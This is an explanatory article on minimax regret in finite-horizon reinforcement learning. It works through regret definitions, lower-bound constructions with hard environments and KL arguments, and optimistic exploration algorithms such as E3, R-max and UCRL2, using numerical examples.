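# Minimax regret in finite-horizon reinforcement learning: lower bounds, matching algorithms and what they imply for adaptation

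## What does regret measure in finite-horizon reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions, observing the results and rewards, and adjusting. The agent does not know at the outset how its environment works, so some of its early choices will be poor, and it cannot recover the reward it forgoes on them. Theorists call this loss regret. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as what the agent loses by having to learn, compared with acting optimally from the start.

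Mathematicians know fairly exactly how much regret an agent must incur when the environment has finitely many states and actions and each attempt has a fixed length.

### States, policies and values

A finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) has S states (the situations an agent can be in) and A actions. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At step h the agent sees its state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. An MDP is tabular when S and A are finite and the theory assumes no similarity between states, so the agent learns nothing about one state from experience in another. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the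 agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities; they add that relaxing this assumption barely changes the limits.

A policy π assigns an action to every state at every step. Even a small environment with 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 12 steps has 2¹²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁶.

To compare policies one needs values. Vₕ(s; π) is the expected reward still to come when the agent stands in state s at step h and follows π to the end of the episode. Qₕ(s, a; π) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. A star marks the values under an optimal policy, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

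Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′), where the sum runs over s′, and V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q⋆ₕ(s, a).

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. No reward follows the last step, so V⋆ is zero after it, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the values by backward induction, starting at the last step and working backwards. In the yardstick environment, this requires computing 240 Q-values, one for each state, action and step, instead of searching through 10³⁶ policies.

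An example small enough to solve by hand has two states, Low and High, and three steps. In Low, the agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0.2 and leaves it in Low, or climb, which gives no reward but takes it to High with probability ½. In High, every action gives a reward of 1 and the agent stays there.

| Step | Q⋆(Low, wait) | Q⋆(Low, climb) | V⋆(Low) | V⋆(High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
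| 2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |

An agent that starts in Low should climb at steps 1 and 2. If it is still in Low at step 3, it should wait, because no time remains to profit from High. The best action depends on the step even though the environment stays the same, so a policy has to specify an action for each step separately.

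### Counting the loss

Over K episodes, with xₖ the starting state of episode k and πₖ the policy the agent plays in it,

Regret(K) = Σ [V⋆₁(xₖ) − V₁(xₖ; πₖ)], where the sum runs over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose an agent plays three episodes of the Low/High environment, each starting in Low, where the optimal policy has value 1.3. In the first episode, the agent knows nothing and waits three times. That policy has value 0.6, so the loss is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. In the second, it climbs at every step. Its only mistake is climbing at step 3, so the policy has value 1.25 and the loss is 0.05. In the third, it plays the optimal policy and loses nothing. Its regret after three episodes is the sum of these losses, 0.75.

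Regret compares expected rewards, so luck within an episode does not change what that episode adds to the sum. If the first climb in the second episode succeeds, the agent collects 2, well above the optimal average of 1.3, but the episode still adds 0.05. Only an outside observer who knows the environment can compute the agent's regret, because the calculation requires V⋆, and hence the transition probabilities that the agent is still trying to learn.

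What matters most is how regret grows with K. An agent that waits forever in Low loses 0.7 per episode: 700 after a thousand episodes, 7,000 after ten thousand. Its average loss never moves. Such linear regret is the mark of an agent that never learns, or that stops learning too soon. (An agent that settles on climbing at every step also has linear regret, only with the gentler slope of 0.05.)

Now suppose regret grows like √K, for example as 5√K. After 100 episodes it is 50, an average of 0.5 per episode. After 10,000 episodes it is 500, an average of 0.05, and after a million the average is 0.005. The total keeps rising, but the average goes to zero because √K divided by K is 1/√K. The square root arises because the error in an average of n observations shrinks like 1/√n. If the loss in episode k likewise shrinks like 1/√k, the losses up to episode K add up to about 2√K.

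The agent that always climbs has regret 0.05K, which is smaller than the regret of the agent with √K growth until episode 10,000. √K regret limits only the sum over episodes, so bad episodes can keep recurring indefinitely if they become rare enough.

### Which average, and over what?

Regret is random. Two runs of the same algorithm in the same environment can produce different transitions and therefore different total regret, so a guarantee has to specify what it covers.

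An expected-regret bound limits the average over runs, so it still allows rare disasters. With an expected regret of 1,000, one run in a hundred could lose nearly 100,000. A high-probability bound instead limits the regret of a single run, except with some small probability δ, and typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) explains how to convert such a bound into an expected one. When the bound fails, regret is at most HK, so failures add at most δHK to the expectation. In the yardstick environment with K = 10,000 and δ = 1/100, that is 1,200. With δ = 1/K it is only 12, while the term log(K/δ) inside the bound rises only from about 14 to about 18. Converting an expected bound into a high-probability one gives a much weaker result, because an expected bound alone does little to constrain the tail. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic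 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasises that high-probability bounds are also limited, because each describes only one point of the distribution and the user has to pick δ beforehand.

Both kinds of bound usually concern the worst case over all environments of the given size. One can also average regret over environments. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines Bayesian regret as the expected regret when the environment is drawn from a known prior distribution, with the expectation taken over both that draw and the agent's experience in the environment.

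Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that Bayesian regret bounds are generally weaker than worst-case bounds. A worst-case bound implies the same Bayesian bound for any prior over the environments it covers, but a Bayesian bound does not imply the same worst-case bound. Suppose an algorithm has regret 10 in an environment with prior probability 99% and regret 1,000 in one with prior probability 1%. Its Bayesian regret is about 20, far below its regret in the second environment. The two measures can differ much only where regret varies much between environments, as *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) observes. They nearly coincide under the least favourable prior. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the lower bound for worst-case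 regret carries over to Bayesian regret under that prior, though not every prior is hard.

### Minimax rates, and when a bound matches

Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case expected regret that any algorithm can achieve:

minimax regret = min over algorithms of max over environments of E[Regret(K)].

Minimax regret fixes the algorithm first and then takes the worst environment for it, so the algorithm has to cope with every environment. If the environment were fixed first, the best algorithm would play that environment's optimal policy and have no regret.

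A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm suffers at least a certain regret on some problem, and an upper bound is a proof that a particular algorithm never suffers more than a certain regret. When the two grow in the same way with S, A, H and K, they match, and the algorithm is minimax-optimal. "Match" can mean that the bounds agree up to a constant factor or, more loosely, up to logarithmic factors as well, which the notation Õ hides. These logarithmic factors can be substantial. Zamir and colleagues put the regret of UCBVI, a well-known algorithm from 2017, at √(H³SAK) times log K, and log K is about 14 for a million episodes.

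The rates themselves depend on whether the transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode (stage-dependent transitions) or stay the same (stage-independent transitions). Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove lower bounds for both cases, and algorithms now match them at least up to logarithms. With K episodes, T = HK steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the conversion is:

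| Transitions | In episodes K | In steps T = HK | For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-dependent | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAT) | about 186√K |
| Stage-independent | √(H²SAK) | √(HSAT) | about 54√K |

The last column omits constants, so it shows growth and relative size but does not predict actual regret. The factor of √H between the rows reflects how much the agent has to learn. With stage-dependent transitions, an agent in the yardstick environment has 240 unknown probability distributions to learn instead of 20. Equivalently, we can include the step number in the state, which gives the environment SH states. Replacing S with SH in the lower row then gives the upper row.

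For small K, the formulas exceed the largest possible regret, HK, because an agent can lose at most H per episode. Chen and colleagues therefore state the stage-dependent lower bound as the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK, up to a constant. The two are equal at K = HSA, which is 240 episodes in the yardstick environment. Before that point, the agent can lose a fixed fraction of the total available reward in the worst case.

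In the original papers, Osband and Van Roy use T for the number of steps, as the table does, but Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use it for the number of episodes. For the stage-independent case, Osband and Van Roy prove an upper bound of H√(SAT) on the Bayesian regret of one algorithm, and Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give the lower bound as √(H²SAT). These bounds differ by a factor of √H even though the expressions are identical, because over K episodes they are √(H³SAK) and √(H²SAK). Goo and Hong list the same gap.

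The regret rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. The table allows a total reward of up to H per episode. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Du, 2026) caps it at 1, which divides the table's stage-independent rate by H and gives √(SAK).

### Two neighbouring problems

In best-policy identification, the agent explores, stops and recommends a single policy. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that policy falls short of the optimum by less than ε. Reward lost during exploration does not count. Regret guarantees convert into PAC guarantees because a policy drawn at random from the K policies the agent played has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. From the rate √(H³SAK), Chen and colleagues derive a requirement of about H³SA/ε² episodes, or 34,560 in the yardstick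 environment for ε = 1, before constants and logarithms.

The other problem is the multi-armed bandit, the special case with H = 1 and S = 1. A gambler faces A slot machines with unknown average payouts and pulls one arm per round. The state never changes, so there is nothing to plan, and the uncertainty comes from noisy rewards instead of unknown transitions. Both rows of the table reduce to √(AK). Bandits are worth understanding first because proofs of the larger rates reduce the full problem to this one.

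A rough calculation explains the bandit rate. Suppose an arm pays Δ less on average than the best arm. Telling the two apart takes about 1/Δ² pulls, and the gambler loses Δ on each, or about 1/Δ in all. With a gap of 0.5, the gambler notices quickly and loses only about 2. With a gap of 0.001, the gambler may never notice in 10,000 rounds, but even pulling the wrong arm every time loses only 10. With A arms and K rounds, the loss is largest at an intermediate gap, where A/Δ, the loss from detecting the inferior arms, equals ΔK, the loss from never detecting them. That happens at Δ = √(A/K), where the loss is √(AK). For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.014 and the loss is about 141.

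## Why can no algorithm avoid this much regret?

A lower bound has to hold for every algorithm, even one that always pulls the second arm of a bandit. That algorithm has no regret when the second arm is the best, so a single environment can't establish the bound. Theorists instead build a family of environments that look almost identical to the agent but have different optimal policies. An algorithm that does well in one of them does badly in others unless it gathers enough data to tell them apart, and it loses reward while gathering that data.

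In one such family for the bandit, every arm pays 1 with probability ½, except one that pays 1 with probability ½ + √(A/K), the hardest gap. Some arm gets no more than K/A of the K pulls, too few to reveal an advantage of that size, so the gambler cannot reliably find the better arm and loses about √(AK). *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) turns this argument into a proof, with a constant of 1/24 in front of √(AK). For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the proof guarantees a loss of only about 6, compared with 141 from the rough calculation, because such proofs are designed to establish the growth rate rather than a tight constant.

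### From two states to a complete proof

Extending the bandit results to environments with many states took about a decade. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that acts for T steps without resets, and measured its regret against the best long-run average reward. The core of their hard environment has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state 1 and no reward otherwise. Every action moves the agent to the other state with a small probability q, except for one action in state 0 that does so with probability q + ε. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, always choosing that action in state 0 raises the average reward from 0.5 to about 0.524. The gain is larger than ε because an agent that reaches state 1 stays there for about ten steps.

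Ignoring constants, an agent that misses the good action loses ε/q per step, and finding that action takes q/ε² observations. If the run lasts only about T = q/ε² steps, the agent loses ε/q on most of them, for a total of √(T/q). Here 1/q is the environment's diameter D, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states furthest apart. To bring in S and A, Jaksch and colleagues join many copies of the two-state environment in a tree and hide the good action in one copy. They prove an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA.

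For some years it was unclear whether the diameter D belonged under the square root. In 2009, Bartlett and Tewari published a lower bound in which a quantity closely related to D was outside it. Osband and Van Roy tried to complete the proof with standard techniques, but could only obtain a bound with D under the root. They suspected that the published proof sketch double counted losses. Suppose one bad decision puts the agent in state 0 for ten steps. The total loss is ten, which can be assigned either to the decision or as one to each step, but the sketch counted ten at every step. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate is √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors.

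In an episodic problem, the horizon H replaces the diameter, because the agent returns to the start after at most H steps. That suggests a lower bound of √(HSAT), or √(H²SAK) in episodes. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, pointed out that stage-dependent transitions make the problem harder. They put H different two-state environments in series, one for each step of the episode, each with its own good action. The agent observes each environment only T/H times, so ε can be √H times larger before the agent notices it, and the bound rises to H√(SAT), or √(H³SAK). This doesn't contradict the regret of about √(HSAT) that an earlier algorithm achieved, because that algorithm's guarantee assumed the same transitions at every step.

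Jin and colleagues gave the intuition for the lower bound and left the formal proof as an exercise. Their construction requires episodes long enough for the agent's movement between the two states to settle into its long-run pattern. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues gave a complete proof using a different family of environments that avoids this requirement. They say that even the smaller bound for stage-independent transitions had lacked a precise proof in the episodic setting.

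### Building the hard environment

Their environment has three special states, and the rest form a tree. With the yardstick's 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, it looks like this.

The agent starts in a waiting state. One action keeps it there and any other action sends it to the root of the tree. It can leave at step 1, 2 or 3, and if it is still there at step 4, it has to leave. In general there are W possible departure steps, and the proof sets W = H/3.

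The tree has seven states: a root, two children and four leaves. Each action leads with certainty to a different child, so the agent can choose which leaf to reach. It reaches the leaf d steps after leaving the waiting state, where d = 3 is the number of levels in the tree. An agent that leaves at step 1 therefore arrives at step 4.

From a leaf, either action sends the agent to one of two final states, Good or Bad, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Good gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from step 8 onwards, and all other rewards are zero. An agent that reaches Good therefore collects the same total reward whether it arrives early or waits as long as possible. Exactly R = H − W − d = 5 steps carry a reward.

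The chance of reaching Good is ½ for every combination of leaf, action and arrival step except one, for which it is ½ + ε. Suppose the exception is the second action in the third leaf at step 6. Under the optimal policy, the agent then waits for two steps, leaves at step 3, moves down to the third leaf and takes the second action there. This policy has value 5 × (½ + ε). Any policy that never uses that combination has value 2.5.

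Each episode is therefore equivalent to one pull of one arm. An arm is a combination of arrival step, leaf and action. With L leaves, there are M = W × L × A arms, here 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. A successful pull gives a reward of 5. Since W is a third of H and L is at least a quarter of S, the number of arms is of order HSA, while the reward is of order H. A bandit with M arms and rewards of 0 or 1 has regret of order √(MK). Substituting HSA for M and multiplying by H gives H√(HSAK) = √(H³SAK). The factor of H under the root arises because the agent has to find the right arrival step, and the factor outside arises because many steps of reward depend on one transition.

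The tree is very easy to navigate. The bound holds even for an agent that knows the layout, the rewards and the size of ε, and only has to find the one exceptional arm.

### Why the agent cannot find the arm in time

For each arm j from 1 to M, let environment j be the one in which arm j has the advantage ε. Let environment 0 be a reference environment in which no arm has an advantage. Let nⱼ be the number of episodes in which the agent plays arm j, and Eⱼ the expectation in environment j.

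In environment j, each episode spent on any other arm costs Rε in expectation. So

Regret in environment j = Rε × (K − Eⱼ[nⱼ]).

An algorithm can make this zero for one value of j by playing arm j from the start. Averaging over the M environments removes that escape, since the regret in the worst environment is at least the average:

worst regret ≥ RεK × (1 − average over j of Eⱼ[nⱼ]/K).

The average also binds an agent that knows its environment is a random draw from this family, which matters for agents with prior training.

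The remaining step is to show that, for most j, the agent cannot play arm j very often in environment j. The agent plays exactly one arm per episode, so in environment 0 the expected counts E₀[nⱼ] add up to K and average K/M per arm. In environment j, the agent uses the same rule to choose actions from past observations, so it favours arm j more than in environment 0 only to the extent that its observations differ.

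The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that difference. For two distributions P and Q, it is the expected value, under P, of the logarithm of P's probability for the observed data divided by Q's. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows with the evidence that data from P provide against Q. For the whole history of K episodes it splits into a sum over all states, actions and steps, where each term is the expected number of visits times the divergence between the two transition distributions at that point. The agent's own choices cancel out of the ratio, because it applies the same rule in both environments. Environments 0 and j differ at a single point, so a single term survives:

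KL(history in 0, history in j) = E₀[nⱼ] × kl(½, ½ + ε) ≤ 4ε² E₀[nⱼ].

Here kl(p, q) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. For ½ and ½ + ε, it equals −½ log(1 − 4ε²), which is at most 4ε² when ε ≤ ¼. Each play of arm j therefore yields evidence about that arm of order ε², and episodes spent on other arms yield none.

Pinsker's inequality turns evidence into a limit on behaviour. It states that two probabilities p and q differ by at most √(kl(p, q)/2). The share nⱼ/K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history, and no calculation on a history can contain more evidence than the history itself. Hence

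Eⱼ[nⱼ]/K ≤ E₀[nⱼ]/K + √2 × ε × √(E₀[nⱼ]).

Now add this up over all arms. The first terms on the right sum to 1. For the second, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies: M square roots of numbers that add up to K sum to at most √(MK), and they reach that sum when the numbers are all equal. Dividing by M gives an average share of at most 1/M + √2 × ε√(K/M), and therefore

worst regret ≥ RεK × (1 − 1/M − √2 × ε√(K/M)).

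The size of ε is still free. A tiny ε makes mistakes cheap, while a large one lets the agent find the arm quickly and drives the bracket towards zero. The right-hand side is largest at

ε = (1 − 1/M)/(2√2) × √(M/K), where it equals R(1 − 1/M)²√(MK)/(4√2).

(Darwiche Domingues and colleagues print the factor 1 − 1/M to the first power in the second expression. The maximisation gives the square, and their final constant survives the correction.)

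Setting W = H/3, and using that L is at least S/4 and R at least H/3, they arrive at their theorem. For every algorithm there is an environment with stage-dependent transitions in which, for K ≥ HSA,

expected regret ≥ √(H³SAK)/(48√6).

The theorem assumes at least 6 states and 2 actions, a number of states that fills the tree exactly, and a horizon of at least 3d. W = H/3 is a good compromise because more departure steps mean more arms but fewer steps of reward. If we ignore the depth of the tree, (H − W)√W is largest at exactly this value.

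### The 32 arms in numbers

With a million episodes, the hardest advantage is ε = (31/32)/(2√2) × √(32/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0019, so the exceptional arm succeeds about 50.19% of the time and all others 50%. An agent that spreads its episodes evenly plays each arm 31,250 times. The standard error of a success rate after that many tries is about 0.0028, which is larger than the advantage.

An agent that never played the right arm would lose 5 × 0.0019 ≈ 0.0097 per episode, or about 9,690 in all. The bracket in the last inequality comes to 0.484, so no algorithm can play the right arm in more than about 52% of its episodes, averaged over the 32 environments. The lower bound on regret is therefore 0.484 × 9,690, or about 4,690. With the factor to the first power, as printed, it would be about 4,840.

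The theorem's closed form gives a smaller lower bound, √(12³ × 10 × 2 × 1,000,000)/(48√6) ≈ 1,580. The threefold gap arises because the closed form rounds three quantities down. It uses 4 rewarded steps instead of 5, 2.5 leaves instead of 4, and ½ instead of (31/32)² ≈ 0.94.

| Episodes K | Hardest ε | Regret from the last inequality | Regret from the closed form | Inequality's regret per episode |
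|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.125 | 73 | 24 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 469 | 158 | 0.047 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 4,690 | 1,580 | 0.0047 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00019 | 46,900 | 15,800 | 0.00047 |

In this environment the sharper figure is 4.69√K, about a fortieth of the 186√K given by the rate without its constant. An algorithm could match the lower bound in every exponent and still have about forty times the proven minimum regret.

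The hard environment in the second column changes with K. Whoever picks it must know how long the agent will play, and makes ε smaller for a longer run. The theorem therefore does not give a single environment in which regret grows like √K forever. Regret in a fixed environment can grow much more slowly in the long run, and *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) works with lower bounds for that case.

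The condition K ≥ HSA, which is 240 episodes here, keeps ε under ¼. For runs of at most 240 episodes, the same inequality works with a fixed ε. Setting ε = 0.1 guarantees an average loss of at least 0.29 per episode, so regret grows in proportion to K at first. Chen and colleagues use a different method to prove a lower bound for every K, starting with two-state environments and extending them to S states.

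### Transitions that stay the same, and trees that are too deep

If the transition probabilities have to be the same at every step, the advantage of the exceptional leaf and action can no longer be limited to one step that the agent must find. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues therefore remove the waiting state from the construction. The agent starts at the root, the exceptional leaf and action keep their advantage at every step, and Good gives reward from the moment the agent arrives. The number of arms falls from W × L × A to L × A, which is of order SA, and the bound becomes √(H²SAK).

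Without waiting, the same seven-state tree gives 8 arms and 9 rewarded steps. For a million episodes, the calculation gives a regret of about 3,450, compared with 4,690 with waiting. The ratio is only 1.36, although the two rates differ by a factor of √12 ≈ 3.5. Waiting multiplies the number of arms by four but uses up steps that could have earned rewards, and at H = 12 the two effects nearly cancel. For a long horizon and a shallow tree, the ratio is about 0.38√H, so at 1,000 steps it would be about 12.

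The proof assumes that the tree is shallow, with d at most H/3, so that the agent has time to get from the root to a leaf and still collect a reward. A tree with A branches at each node needs about log_A S levels to hold S states, so if S is enormous and H is small, the agent runs out of steps. Jaksch and colleagues need their condition on the diameter for a related reason, because with A actions per state, no environment can have a diameter much below log_A S.

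For such cases, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build a smaller tree from about A^(H/3 − 2) of the states and merge the others into Good or Bad. This replaces S in the bound with the smaller of S and A^(H/3 − 2). When A^(H/3 − 2) is smaller, the bound grows exponentially with H, because every three extra steps of horizon let the tree grow by a level and multiply the reachable leaves by A. With 4 actions, at most 16 states count towards the bound at a horizon of 12, and at most 65,536 at a horizon of 30. The exponential bound is still lower than √(H³SAK), because it applies only when S is larger than A^(H/3 − 2). They state this version for at least 11 states, 4 actions and 6 steps. It no longer requires the states to fill the tree exactly, but its constant is unspecified.

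### How long it takes to find a good policy

The same environments limit best-policy identification. For every algorithm that is (ε, δ)-PAC in all environments, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that in some environment the expected number of episodes before it stops is at least

(1/3456) × H³SA × log(1/δ)/ε².

The conditions are ε ≤ H/24, δ ≤ 1/16 and H ≥ 4, along with the earlier assumptions about the tree. The permitted shortfall in value is ε, and the exceptional arm's advantage is 2ε/R, so a policy that never plays that arm falls short by 2ε. A policy is good enough only if it plays the arm with probability above ½.

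The algorithm needs this long in environment 0, even though no arm there is better than any other and every recommendation would be correct, because it is not given which environment it is in. In environment j, it must almost always recommend a policy that plays arm j with probability above ½. No policy can do that for two arms at once, so for most arms j, the algorithm must rarely recommend such a policy in environment 0. To behave so differently in environments 0 and j, it needs evidence of about log(1/δ) on arm j, and each visit to the arm supplies at most 16ε²/R². It therefore has to visit each of the M arms about R² log(1/δ)/(16ε²) times. After some loss in the constants, the total is at least MR² log(1/δ)/(32ε²).

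For the yardstick environment, the general formula reduces to 10 log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, and using the actual counts of arms and rewarded steps raises this to 25 log(1/δ)/ε². To come within 0.1 of the optimum with 99% probability, an algorithm needs at least 4,600 episodes by the first formula and 11,500 by the second. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples both numbers, while raising the probability from 99% to 99.99% only doubles them.

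An earlier bound, which Dann and Brunskill proved in 2015, had H² in place of H³. Their proof used S bandits side by side, with the same transitions at every step, and covered only algorithms that recommend a deterministic policy. The newer proof also covers randomised recommendations.

A corollary extends the bound to agents that never stop to recommend a policy. If such an agent plays a deterministic policy in each episode, then in some environment, with probability greater than δ, the number of episodes in which its policy is more than ε worse than the optimum exceeds half the earlier bound, minus one. The proof turns the agent into an identification algorithm by running it for a fixed number of episodes and then recommending the policy it played most often. In this family, every deterministic policy that misses the exceptional arm is 2ε worse than the optimum, so an agent that made mistakes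 in fewer than half the episodes must have played the optimal policy most often. If the agent could always keep its mistakes below the stated number, this procedure would identify the best policy in fewer episodes than the lower bound allows.

Zamir and colleagues report that the best guarantees for identification algorithms still exceed the lower bound by logarithmic factors.

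## How does optimism about the unknown limit regret?

A lower bound does not show that any algorithm comes close to it. The most common way of exploring is to mix random actions with those that currently look best. This does not come close to the bound, because in some environments it needs exponentially many episodes to find any reward. Agents that overestimate whatever they have not yet tried do far better, and a fairly simple proof shows why.

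### Why random exploration fails

This example uses the yardstick's 2 actions and 12 steps, but only two of its ten states, On-track and Lost. At each step, the right action keeps the agent on track and the other sends it to Lost, where it stays until the episode ends. The right action varies from step to step. The only reward is 1, for taking the right action at step 12 while still on track.

Only one of the 2¹² = 4,096 action sequences earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random needs 4,096 episodes on average to find it, and has a 9% chance of not finding it within 10,000. Experience does not help, because nothing distinguishes one action from another before the first reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a chain of this kind and compares it to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an untrained agent also almost never sees a reward.

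The usual scheme, ε-greedy, takes the highest-rated action except with a small probability ε, when it picks one at random. This can be worse than choosing every action at random. Suppose all ratings are still zero and the agent breaks ties the same way every time, so it keeps repeating one default sequence. If that sequence is wrong at 6 of the 12 steps and ε is 0.1, the agent plays the right sequence with probability 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁶, or about once in 87 million episodes. In an experiment in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a purely random agent solved a chain of length 11 within 5,000 episodes, while an ε-greedy agent solved only length 8.

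*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) calls such schemes "dithering" and argues that efficient exploration must persistently seek informative states and actions over several steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls the alternative "deep exploration", in which the agent accepts several steps that teach it nothing in order to reach a state where it can learn something. On the chain, such an agent repeats the actions that have kept it on track so far and then tries a new one. If it knows the transitions are deterministic, each failure permanently rules out one wrong action.

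| Horizon H | Random agent: average episodes to first reward | Directed agent: failures at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 24 |
| 48 | 281 trillion | 48 |

Trusting the current estimates does not work either. Suppose that in the Low/High environment the agent's first climb fails. The estimated chance of success is now zero, so waiting looks better and the agent never climbs again. An estimate that is too low stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Optimism helps because an estimate that is too high leads the agent to try the action, and the results then bring the estimate down.

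### Known and unknown states

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) gave the first algorithm that provably avoids exponential learning time in general finite MDPs. Earlier guarantees were asymptotic. For example, Q-learning, which updates its action values directly after each step, converges if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but the theorem does not specify how to ensure this.

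Their algorithm, E³ (for Explicit Explore or Exploit), treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it plans with a reduced model that keeps the known states and merges all others into a single absorbing state without reward. It computes two policies in this model, one that maximises reward and one that maximises the chance of reaching the merged state. If the first policy is close enough to optimal, the agent plays it. Otherwise it plays the second to explore.

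One of the two policies always serves its purpose. Suppose the optimal policy earns at least α more per episode than any policy can earn within the known states. That difference has to come from episodes in which the optimal policy leaves them. No episode earns more than H, so it must leave with probability at least α/H, and the exploring policy does so at least as often. For α = 0.6 and H = 12 the probability is 5%, so at least about one exploring episode in twenty reaches an unknown state. A state becomes known after a limited number of visits, so the exploring has to end. (Kearns and Singh's agent acts without resets, and the time a policy needs to approach its long-run average reward takes the place of H, but the argument is the same.)

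Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. The agent starts with a fictitious model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the model's assumptions about that action with the frequencies it has observed. It always plays the policy that is optimal in its current model, and it cannot tell in advance whether that policy will lead to an action it does not know well. If it does, the agent learns something. If it does not, the model is accurate wherever the policy goes, and since the optimal value in the model is never much below the true optimum, the policy is nearly optimal.

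Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this property because they also studied games, in which an opponent can stop the agent from carrying out a plan to explore. Optimistic starting values were already a familiar technique, and Brafman and Tennenholtz supplied the missing justification for them.

Both guarantees are polynomial but very large. In E³, the number of tries that makes a state known grows as (number of states × planning time / ε)⁴, where ε is the tolerated error. With 10 states, a planning time of 12 and a tolerance of 0.1 in average reward, that is 1,200⁴, or about 2 trillion, before constants and logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues worked out the regret that the two guarantees imply. The required number of steps grows like 1/ε³, so after T steps the average loss is about T^(−1/3) and the total loss about T^(2/3). For a million episodes of 12 steps, T^(2/3) is about 52,000, while √T is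 about 3,500.

### The price of doubting whole distributions

R-MAX treats an action as completely unknown until its count reaches a threshold, and as known from then on. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, lets uncertainty shrink gradually instead. For each state and action, the agent regards a transition distribution as plausible if its distance from the observed frequencies is at most

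√(14 S log(2At/δ)/n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the action there, t is the current step, and the distance is the sum over all next states of the absolute differences in probability (the L1 distance). Among all environments that it can assemble from plausible distributions and rewards, the agent finds the one with the highest achievable average reward and plays a nearly optimal policy for it.

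The search is fairly simple. For each action, the agent moves as much probability as the permitted distance allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It computes a new policy only when its count of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

With high probability the true environment is among the plausible ones, so the best plausible environment is at least as good as the true one. Jaksch and colleagues use this to derive a regret of at most 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)), where D is the diameter. Their lower bound is of order √(DSAT). For the finite-horizon problem with stage-independent transitions, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives the corresponding upper bound as HS√(AT). This exceeds the lower rate √(HSAT) by a factor of √(HS), which is about 11 in the yardstick environment.

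The unnecessary factor of √S comes from the width of the plausible set, which has to allow for errors in all S probabilities at once to ensure that it contains the true distribution. Suppose an action leads to each of 10 next states with probability 0.1, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. Each observed frequency is off by about 0.0076 on average, so the L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is about 0.076. If the values of the next states range from 0 to 12, this error can distort the expected value by up to 0.45.

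But the distortion is that large only if the valuable states are exactly those that came up too often in the sample. If the values were fixed before sampling, say at 12 for five of the states and 0 for the rest, overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel, and the average error would be about 0.15. The larger distortion is about 3 times that, close to a factor of √10.

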